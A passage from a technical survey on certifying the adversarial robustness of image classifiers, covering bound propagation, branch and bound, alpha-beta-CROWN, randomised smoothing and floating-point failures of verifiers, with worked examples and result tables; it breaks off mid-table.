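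Interval arithmetic passes only these limits from layer to layer. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 2ε, so h1 + h2 is at most 4ε and the margin is at least 1.5 − 4ε. This bound is valid but loose, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both sums use the same x2. The first unit reaches 2ε only at (ε, ε) and the second only at (ε, −ε), so no single input brings both to 2ε.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, show the same loss without any ReLU. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the total (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) equals 2·x1 and lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. Such errors compound with depth. To save memory, they replaced tighter bounds with interval arithmetic inside parts of some digit classifiers. The lower bounds remained sound but shifted by up to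 5.64 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

A linear relaxation keeps each bound as a formula in the inputs. For a unit whose sum can have either sign, called undecided here and "unstable" in most papers, it allows any output in the triangle formed by h ≥ 0, h ≥ u and the sloping upper line. In this region a is −2ε and b is 2ε, so the upper line is h ≤ u/2 + ε. Adding the two units gives

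h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + ε + (x1 − x2)/2 + ε = x1 + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

The x2 terms cancel, which cannot happen with interval arithmetic. The remaining error comes from the triangles. At (ε, 0), both sums and both true outputs are ε, but the upper line allows 1.5ε for each output.

| Method | Largest h1 + h2 allowed | Lower bound on the margin | Proves robustness for ε below | Bound at ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
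| Interval arithmetic | 4ε | 1.5 − 4ε | 0.375 | −0.9 |
| Linear relaxation | 3ε | 1.5 − 3ε | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Exact minimum | 2ε | 1.5 − 2ε | 0.75 | 0.3 |

In a deep network, a method called CROWN applies the same idea backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces the ReLU outputs with lines, using the upper line for a unit that lowers the margin and a lower line for a unit that raises it. It continues until the bound is a linear formula in the original inputs. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares the running time to that of one gradient computation. The method also needs the limits a and b for every unit, which it can find by applying the same procedure to that unit's sum.

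### How good a linear relaxation can be

The two triangles cannot prove a lower bound on the margin greater than 1.5 − 3ε, because the values x1 = ε, x2 = 0 and h1 = h2 = 1.5ε satisfy every constraint in both triangles and give exactly that margin. No real input produces these outputs, but a method that uses only the triangles cannot rule them out.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) brought the existing verifiers based on linear relaxation into one framework, which provably has a best possible bound. Computing that bound took more than 22 CPU-years. On MNIST and CIFAR networks, with either ordinary or robust training, it did little to close the gap between the faster verifiers and PGD. The experiments showed that the best bound falls well short of the truth for the networks tested, but this is not a mathematical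 result about all networks.

The name "barrier" can suggest that treating units one at a time is the problem. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) shows otherwise, with a tighter relaxation that still considers single units. The triangle describes a unit by its sum alone, whereas the tighter relaxation uses the separate inputs that make up the sum. On the example network this is enough to give the exact answer. Since x1 is at most ε and x2 is at least −ε,

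max(0, x1 + x2) ≤ ε + x2.

Similarly, h2 ≤ ε − x2. The two bounds sum to 2ε, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 2ε. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm that uses such inequalities outperformed the strongest possible method restricted to triangles. The algorithm is not exact for networks in general, because finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original problem.

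Other verifiers relax several units together. For the example network, the joint constraint h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + ε holds throughout the region and also gives the exact minimum.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can divide the region into cases and bound each one separately. This method, called branch and bound, usually splits on whether an undecided unit's input sum is positive or negative. Within each case that unit is exactly linear, so the verifier no longer needs the triangle to approximate it.

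At ε = 0.6 the example network is robust, but the linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.3, so the first result is "unknown". The table shows the rest of the search.

| Case | Upper bound on h1 + h2 | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | x1 + 1.2 ≤ 1.8 | −0.3 | Split on x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.6 ≤ 1.2 | 0.3 | Robust |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.6 ≤ 1.8 | −0.3 | Split on x1 − x2 |
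| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 1.2 | 0.3 | Robust |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 ≤ 1.2 | 0.3 | Robust |

When x1 + x2 is negative or zero, the first unit outputs zero and only the second needs a relaxation. When x1 + x2 is positive, the first unit outputs x1 + x2, but the relaxation of the second is still too loose, so the verifier splits again. The three cases marked "robust" cover the whole region, so they prove robustness.

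The same three cases give a bound of 1.5 − 2ε at every radius ε, so this proof works for any ε below 0.75. At ε = 0.8 the bound is −0.1 even in the last case, where both units' states are fixed. When every unit's state is fixed, minimising over the inputs in that case gives an exact bound, which some input attains. Here that input is (0.8, 0), and it is a counterexample because the bound is negative. Repeated splitting eventually fixes every unit's state, so branch and bound is complete if it solves these final cases exactly.

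A verifier can also cut the input region itself, and Li, Zhong and colleagues describe a rule for choosing where. For each input, the verifier multiplies the region's width along that input by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, then halves the region along the input with the largest product. At ε = 0.6 the coefficient of x2 is zero, so the verifier cuts along x1. The half with x1 below zero has a lower bound of 0.7, but the other half has a lower bound of −0.1 and must be cut again. Its two quarters have bounds of 0.42 and 0.06, so three boxes are enough for the proof. Cutting inputs suits problems with few inputs, such as controllers, but an image has far too many for a verifier to halve them all.

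### Why the cost can grow exponentially

A network with n undecided units can have up to 2^n combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Units whose sums keep the same sign throughout the region need no splitting. If the original input of the example network were (−1, 0) instead of (0, 0), both units would stay inactive for any ε below 0.5, and even interval arithmetic would give the exact margin. Larger regions usually leave more units undecided, so a verifier may prove robustness at a small radius in seconds and time out at a larger one.

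A result by Katz and colleagues suggests that no algorithm avoids this growth in every case. They show that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete, so a method that always answered quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

Their proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. The problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three terms to be true. One can build a version of the translation with a single margin. Give each variable an input xj between 0 and 1, so that the region is the L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, …, 0.5). A term t equals xj, or 1 − xj if the clause negates the variable. The margin is

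m(x) = Σ over clauses of max(0, 1 − t1 − t2 − t3) + Σ over variables of (0.5 − |xj − 0.5|).

Nothing in either sum can be negative. The second sum is zero only if every xj is exactly 0 or 1, and then the first is zero only if every clause has a true term. The margin can therefore reach zero exactly when the clauses can all be satisfied at once. The margin is positive at the centre of the region, so the network classifies the original input correctly. Two ReLU units can compute each absolute value, since |v| = max(0, v) + max(0, −v). A complete verifier that checks this network for robustness at ε = 0.5 therefore also solves the logic problem.

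Katz and colleagues use similar parts but place several conditions on the outputs. An input of 0.5 also satisfies their printed condition for keeping each input near 0 or 1, a mistake that is not present in the second sum above.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and many networks need far fewer than 2^n cases. Training makes a large difference. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that verifiers still cannot certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite steady progress in the algorithms. Networks trained to keep the verifier's bounds tight are much easier to certify. Surprisingly, the loosest bounds, from interval arithmetic, have worked best for this kind of training. De Palma attributes this to the bounds being relatively smooth and continuous.

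### What α,β-CROWN adds

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound. It first runs PGD to look for an easy counterexample, then tries a single pass of linear bounds, and splits the problem into cases only if both fail.

The α in its name stands for the slopes of the lower lines. For an undecided unit, h ≥ α × u is valid for any α between 0 and 1, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the margin is 0.25 + max(0, x) − x/2, with x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.25. Replacing the ReLU with α × x gives a lower bound of

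0.25 − |α − 0.5|.

A slope of 0 or 1 gives a bound of −0.25, which proves nothing, while a slope of 0.5 gives the exact value. The verifier improves the slopes by gradient ascent. It can stop at any time, because every allowed slope gives a valid bound. In the two-input network both units lower the margin, so the bound uses only their upper lines and changing α has no effect.

The β stands for multipliers that bring the split constraints into the calculation. In the last case in the branch-and-bound table, both units are active and h1 + h2 equals 2·x1. If a deeper network fed this total into another ReLU unit, that unit would look undecided without the split constraints, because 2·x1 could lie anywhere between −1.2 and 1.2. But the constraints require x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 to be non-negative, so x1 must be too, and the new unit is active.

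To use this information, the verifier subtracts non-negative multiples of the two sums and minimises

2·x1 − β1 × (x1 + x2) − β2 × (x1 − x2)

over the whole square. Within the case being considered, the subtraction can only lower the value, so the result is a valid lower bound there. With both multipliers at 0 it is −1.2, with both at 0.5 it is −0.6, and with both at 1 it is exactly 0. The new unit is then known to be active and needs no split.

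Wang and colleagues prove that this bound equals the linear program's optimum under the same splits when the slopes and multipliers are optimal and the limits on the hidden units are fixed. Their method can also tighten those limits during the calculation, which often gives a better bound than the linear program. The multipliers can also be used to detect combinations of states that no input in the region can produce, because the bound for such a combination can rise without limit. Plain CROWN cannot detect these combinations, so branch and bound with CROWN alone is not complete.

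These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for thousands of cases at once. The next table gives results for one CIFAR-10 network on 100 robustness questions, each with a one-hour limit. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which unit to split.

| Verifier | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
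| CROWN-style bounds on a GPU, no split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

Linear programming took about 2.3 seconds per branch, while β-CROWN with FSB took less than a millisecond. Examining cases quickly helped β-CROWN far more than examining fewer would have. The times for the other verifiers come from their own developers, so hardware differences may explain part of the gap.

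If the search stops early, the result is still sound, because the smallest bound among the remaining cases holds for the whole region. Wang and colleagues measured certified accuracy this way with their verifier. In the next table, PRIMA is a verifier that relaxes several units together. The last column gives an upper bound from PGD. All figures are percentages, and the radii differ between rows.

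| Data and network | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 15.8 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 44.5 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 42.1 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

The two CNN rows use 200 images each and the others 1,000. The two bounds for the ResNet are equal, so its figure is exact. CROWN certified only 1% of the images for CNN-A-Adv, although at least 70.5% were robust. On CNN-B-Adv, an adversarially trained network, 18.5% of the images remain undecided even after branch and bound.

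Later versions of α,β-CROWN add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real counterexample must satisfy but some false solutions of the relaxation violate. The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + ε would be such a cut for the example network, since it excludes the false point with both outputs at 1.5ε. One method, BICCOS, derives its cuts from the search. If the verifier has proved robustness whenever two particular units are both active, any counterexample must have at least one of them inactive, and this constraint also holds in every other branch.

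Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first in the 2025 competition. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, uses a technique from logic solvers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that it records impossible combinations of states so it can skip every later case containing them. They also find that GPU memory limits α,β-CROWN, and that during branch and bound the slopes for individual units take up more of that memory than the network's weights do.

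### Tightening both bounds with E-Globe

A lower bound of −0.3 on M(ε) doesn't show whether the verifier is close to a proof or whether an adversarial example exists. An upper bound helps to distinguish these cases, and the margin at any allowed input is one. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) combines lower bounds from β-CROWN with upper bounds from a more thorough search than PGD.

The search writes each undecided unit's sum as u = p − q and its output as h = p, with three conditions:

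p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p × q = 0.

The last condition forces p or q to be zero. A sum of 0.6 gives p = 0.6 and q = 0, and a sum of −0.6 gives p = 0 and q = 0.6, so p is exactly the ReLU output. A general nonlinear solver then searches for the smallest margin. Any solution corresponds to a real input, up to a tiny tolerance on p × q, and running the network on that input confirms its margin.

E-Globe stops and returns "safe" if the lower bound is positive, or "unsafe" if the upper bound is negative. It also stops when the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance of each other, and then returns the interval between them. That interval may contain zero, which leaves robustness undecided, so Li, Kazi and colleagues class their method as formally incomplete.

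The upper bound comes from a local search, so it may be far from the minimum. Li and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, a solution is the best one for its combination of active and inactive units if no undecided unit has both p and q equal to zero. On the example network at ε = 0.6, the input (−0.3, 0) passes this test. Both units are inactive there, and the margin is 1.5 for every input with that combination, but the true minimum over the region is 0.3. PGD also got stuck in this flat area, and the theorem does not guarantee that the solver will leave it.

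In experiments, E-Globe's upper bounds were nevertheless very close to the minima found by mixed-integer programming. Li and colleagues used the first 100 CIFAR-10 images and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. At a radius of 0.03, the average error was 0.003 for E-Globe and 0.204 for PGD. They also report that E-Globe gave an upper bound on all 100 images and PGD on only 42%, but they counted PGD as giving no bound when it found no adversarial example. Any input that PGD visits gives a valid upper bound, so the average errors are the fairer comparison.

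For ten MNIST images at a radius of 0.1, E-Globe's upper bound had an average error of 0.43, compared with 35.53 for α-CROWN's lower bound. The larger error shows how loose a single pass of linear bounds can be, but only the lower bound could prove robustness. E-Globe's search took 1.4 seconds on average, while mixed-integer programming took 161 seconds and returned the exact minimum.

E-Globe also uses the upper-bound search to guide the splitting. The search's solution suggests which units are active at the worst input, and E-Globe scores splits higher if they match this pattern. After each split, the solver starts from the previous solution, which made it two to five times as fast in one example.

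The lower bound for the whole region must be the smallest of the bounds for the remaining cases. The pseudocode in the paper takes the largest of the old bound and the two new ones, so the entire region could be certified on the basis of one easy case. The accompanying explanation refers to all remaining cases, so this may be a misprint.

There is much less evidence for the complete system than for its upper bounds. Li and colleagues tested the full combination on a single CIFAR-10 image, for which mixed-integer programming took over 2,000 seconds. They varied the tolerance from 0.01 to 1 and report speed-ups of two to three orders of magnitude, depending on its value. A larger tolerance saves more time but makes the final interval more likely to contain zero.

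## Certifying with random noise: guarantees that hold with high probability

Complete verifiers have to settle the undecided units inside a network, so they run out of time on networks large enough for ordinary photographs. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far an attacker must move the input to change that vote. They used this result to certify classifiers for full-size ImageNet images, which only smoothing could do at the time.

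Let f be the original classifier, usually called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class c with the highest probability

P(f(x + z) = c),

where every entry of z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 size of about 194, whereas the certificates it can support stop at about 1.9. An ordinary network has never seen images this noisy and often misreads them, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

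### Why the vote cannot change nearby

Suppose f returns class A with probability p, above one half, on copies of x with random noise added. An attacker then adds a change δ of L2 length ‖δ‖ to x.

1. Noisy copies of the altered input follow the same bell-shaped distribution as before, shifted by δ.
2. The proof uses only one fact about f, which is that it returns A on a share p of the copies around x. It therefore considers the worst classifier with that property, the one that returns A least often after the shift.
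3. The shift makes points in the direction of δ more likely and points on the opposite side less likely. The worst classifier returns A everywhere behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and nowhere beyond it.
4. To leave a share p of the copies behind it, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
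5. The shift moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified L2 radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the certificate depends only on p, so the method works with any classifier, regardless of the network's size or design. R is also the largest radius that p can justify, because the worst classifier in step 3 is possible and its vote changes just beyond R.

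Like the bound in DeepGame, the formula divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹ of a class's smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. The constant therefore depends only on the noise level σ and doesn't have to be derived from the network's weights.

### Smoothing the example network

The two-input network is simple enough that p can be calculated exactly at the original input (0, 0). The network's own safe L2 radius there is 0.75. The last column gives the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies could certify for any classifier, with a 0.1% chance of error.

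| σ | Probability of the correct class | Radius from exact p | Most that 100,000 copies can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 0.750 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 99.86% | 0.749 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 92.07% | 0.705 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 68.03% | 0.469 | 3.81 |
| 2 | 47.34% | None, the vote is wrong | 7.62 |

Too much noise makes the vote unreliable. With too little noise, the vote is nearly unanimous, and the number of noisy copies limits the radius a tester can certify. At σ = 0.1, a tester could prove only about half of the true radius.

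The certificate applies to the vote g and not to the original network f, so an operator who certifies g and then deploys f has no guarantee. At σ = 0.5, the input (0.74, 0) has a positive margin of 0.02, so the network classifies it correctly, but a narrow majority of noisy copies cross the boundary and the vote is wrong. Conversely, a network with a tiny pocket of errors right next to x has a safe radius close to zero, but hardly any noisy copies land in the pocket, so the vote can have a large certified radius.

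### What a sample can certify

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it.

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, A.
2. Run it on n fresh copies and count how many times it returns A.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the probability of A, using a method that sets the bound too high with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it as p and return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

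If all n copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. The next table shows how the radius depends on the sample, also for α = 0.001.

| Copies | Copies that agree | p | Radius | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 | 1.98σ | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.29σ | 1.1 |
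| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ | 2.2 |

A vote of 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, even for a classifier that always returns A and so has an infinite safe radius. Extra copies raise this limit very slowly. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million. In plots of certified accuracy against radius, the curve for each noise level therefore drops suddenly to zero at its limit.

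The 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate. It is not the chance that an attack succeeds, because g either is or is not robust within the stated radius. The 0.1% applies to each input separately, so a test set of 10,000 images could contain up to ten false certificates on average. These would inflate certified accuracy by up to 0.1 percentage points, which is why Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy.

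### Abstention and cost

A deployed system cannot compute the exact vote either, so it has to sample. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure returns the leading class only if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant, and otherwise abstains. If 100 votes split between two classes, the leader needs at least 67 of them at α = 0.001. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

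Those images were unaltered. Just inside the certified radius, an attacker may be able to bring the two leading classes almost level, so that the system abstains most of the time even though g's answer never changes. Whether this matters depends on what the system does when it abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. For example, the winner keeps at least 80% of the probability within a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 0.84), enough that a vote of 100 copies almost never abstains. For a unanimous sample of 100,000 at σ = 0.5, this smaller radius is about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the full certified radius.

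Certification takes far more computation than prediction. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies and 110 seconds to certify one with 100,000. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify all 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether an input is robust at one chosen radius can stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) develops confidence bounds that stay valid however often the evaluator checks them. On CIFAR-10, this method needed an average of 531 noisy copies at a radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. At a radius of 2, it needed 2,130 instead of 4,623.

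### From L2 to L∞

A change of at most ε in each of n values has an L2 size of at most √n × ε. An L2 radius of R therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of R/√n. For an ImageNet image √n is about 388, so a radius of 1.9 guarantees only 0.0049, or about 1.25/255. That covers a change of one step out of 255 in every value, but not a change of two. The usual L∞ radius for ImageNet, 4/255, would require an L2 radius of about 6.1.

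Converting R to an L∞ radius gives the largest L∞ radius that can be proved from p alone. For any change to the input longer than R, including one spread evenly over all the pixels, there is a base classifier with the same p whose vote changes. A better L∞ certificate would need a different kind of noise or more knowledge about the network.

Different noise doesn't help much. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that if noise guarantees an L∞ radius of ε for every base classifier, its typical size per pixel must grow at least in proportion to √n × ε. For ε = 8/255 on ImageNet, √n × ε is about 12 times the full range from black to white, though the exact requirement also depends on a constant and on the winning class's lead. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*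 (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise that is independent in each pixel. Within that family, certificates from Gaussian noise scale with n essentially as well as those from any other noise.

Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise must eventually obscure the image. That conclusion is less certain when the same picture is represented at a higher resolution, because Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images remain recognisable under more noise. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the width and height should tolerate about twice the σ. Since √n also doubles, the L∞ guarantee would by this reasoning stay the same. The guarantee would still be very small. The theorem leaves open only certificates that use facts about a particular network.

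### The best results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy rose sharply once researchers stopped training a special classifier for noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, usually over many steps, but here the model denoises each noisy copy in a single step because repeated steps tend to add details that belong to another class. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f.

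In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier further on the denoiser's errors. They adjusted the noise added to each training image to make the denoised image harder to classify correctly, then trained on the denoised image. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with the noise level σ in brackets.

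| Work | Classifier | Images tested | L2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 500 | 49 (0.25) | 37 (0.5) | 29 (0.5) | 19 (1.0) | 12 (1.0) |
| Carlini and colleagues | BEiT large, with denoiser | 1,000 | 71.1 (0.25) | 54.3 (0.5) | 38.1 (0.5) | 29.5 (1.0) | 13.1 (1.0) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | BEiT-v2 base, with denoiser | 100 | 74 (0.5) | 64 (0.5) | 56 (0.5) | 40 (1.0) | 29 (1.0) |

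Cohen and colleagues' summary lists σ = 0.5 for the radius of 2.0, but the maximum radius at that noise level is 1.9. Carlini and colleagues give a clean accuracy of 44% for the same entry, which matches the network with σ = 1.0.

No single classifier achieves all the figures in a row. At σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues' system certifies 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5 and none at 1.0, because testing 10,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above 0.8 at that noise level. Protection at 2.0 requires σ = 1.0, which reduces the share of images certified at 0.5 to 50.0%. Clean accuracy also falls, from 82.8% at σ = 0.25 to 60.0% at σ = 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces this conflict by using a second network to choose the noise level for each input. The basic theorem requires the same σ at the original and altered inputs, so this approach also needs a guarantee that an attacker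 cannot change the choice.

Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best results to date, but they tested only 100 images, so their 74% at a radius of 0.5 has a standard error of more than four points and is statistically indistinguishable from 71.1%. Their lead at radii of 1.5 and 3.0 is too large to attribute to chance. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. They report beating diffusion-based methods on ImageNet by 5.3% on average, and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. Hedayatnia and colleagues' ImageNet comparison does not include this network, so it is unclear which of the two methods is better.

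On CIFAR-10, the best system depends on the radius. Carlini and colleagues' vision transformer, fine-tuned on denoised images, has a certified accuracy of 79.3% at radius 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, both with σ = 0.25 on the full test set. Hedayatnia and colleagues do better at larger radii, with 54.6% at 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0, compared with the transformer's 48.7% and 35.5%. They used a smaller network, a ResNet-110, and tested it on 500 images. They must have used σ of at least 0.5 for radius 1.0, since σ = 0.25 cannot certify that radius with 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

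### Comparison with deterministic certificates

The closest deterministic competitor also works in L2. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of up to two billion parameters from layers that never increase the L2 distance between two inputs. Such networks have a known Lipschitz constant, so certifying an input takes only one run of the network, as Brau and colleagues explain.

The saving comes with lower accuracy. The largest LipNeXt network certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 54.3% and 77.1% for Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), while the smoothed vision transformer certifies 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. LipNeXt may do better at very small radii. It certifies 81.7% at 36/255 (about 0.14), and the nearest smoothing figure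 is 79.3% at 0.25.

| | Randomised smoothing | Lipschitz-bounded network | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the guarantee | The vote under noise | The network | The network |
| Chance of a false certificate | At most α per input | None, if the bound is sound | None, if the verifier is sound |
| Norm in which it works best | L2 | L2 | L∞ |
| Cost per certificate | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 runs | One run | Seconds to hours, with possible timeouts |
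| Demands on the network | Accuracy under noise | Special layers | Limited size, and usually special training |

De Palma considers smoothing and Lipschitz bounds outside the scope of work on L∞, for the reason given in the third row. Evaluators whose threat model uses L∞ will therefore usually need branch and bound, while those who need an L2 certificate for a large existing classifier have little choice but to use smoothing.

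## Checking the verifier: rounding errors, bugs and wrong answers

A deterministic certificate is guaranteed to be correct only if the verifier is sound and the network it analysed behaves exactly like the one in use. Most verifiers analyse a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation. The verifier itself may be unsound, because it usually rounds its own calculations too and is a large program that may contain bugs.

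### A sum that depends on its order

Single-precision arithmetic stores each number in 32 bits and keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2^24 (16,777,216) it can therefore represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 2^24 gives a result halfway between two of them, and the default rule rounds it back to 2^24. Hence

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1.

Double precision, which uses 64 bits, gives 1 both times. A neural network's calculations are mostly long sums, and the order in which a computer adds the terms depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs it processes at once.

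Rounding errors are usually tiny, but a network can magnify them. Suppose the last step of the two-input network adds 2^24 to the margin and then subtracts it. With real numbers this changes nothing, so the maximum safe radius is still 0.75. In single precision, any margin from 0 to 1 becomes 0, and any margin between 1 and 3 becomes 2. The computed margin is still positive at the original input, but at (0.25, 0) it is 0, while the true margin is 1. The deployed network therefore fails at a distance of 0.25. If the library cancels the two large constants first, the radius returns to 0.75.

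### Counterexamples to a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for rounding failures in networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using PGD attacks, then verified them with MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier, at L∞ radii of 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. MIPVerify's solver works in double precision, while the networks ran in single precision.

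1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just reports that the network is robust there.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the input in the region with the smallest margin, which is now barely above zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of that input, staying inside the region, and keep those that lower the computed margin.

They tried this on 32 images from each data set with five ways of computing a convolution, the main operation in image networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample to a "robust" verdict.

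| Convolution method | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but rounds less accurately, and it was the easiest to exploit. In 18 cases the third step was unnecessary because the network already misclassified the input from the second step.

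The darkened images are deliberately close to the limit of what MIPVerify will certify, so the 82 cases provide little evidence of how often a verdict on an ordinary test image is false. An incomplete verifier also has some accidental protection, because its loose bounds leave a margin for rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. But Jia and Rinard also defeated CROWN by choosing the weights themselves. They built a network with a hidden unit that, in exact arithmetic, narrowly fails to activate anywhere in the region. Rounding activated it and changed the predicted class under all five convolution methods.

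Jia and Rinard warn that claiming a slightly smaller radius than the one verified, such as 0.09999 instead of 0.1, does not guarantee robustness, because the rounding error may be much larger than the margin. In the two-input network with the added constant, a proof at 0.74 would be correct in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network would still fail at 0.25.

### Networks that change with the machine

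Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a formula, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs the deployed network can produce. To test verifiers for practical soundness, they added a hidden trigger to an MNIST classifier with 98.11% accuracy. The trigger is a unit that computes a sum like the one above, and when the sum comes out at a particular value, the network misclassifies nearly every input.

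One trigger responds to the precision of the arithmetic. The version aimed at 32-bit machines had an accuracy of 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic and 98.11% in 64-bit. Three other triggers respond to the order in which numbers are added. The next table gives their accuracy in eight deployment settings. Batch size is the number of images processed together.

| Library and hardware | Batch size | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
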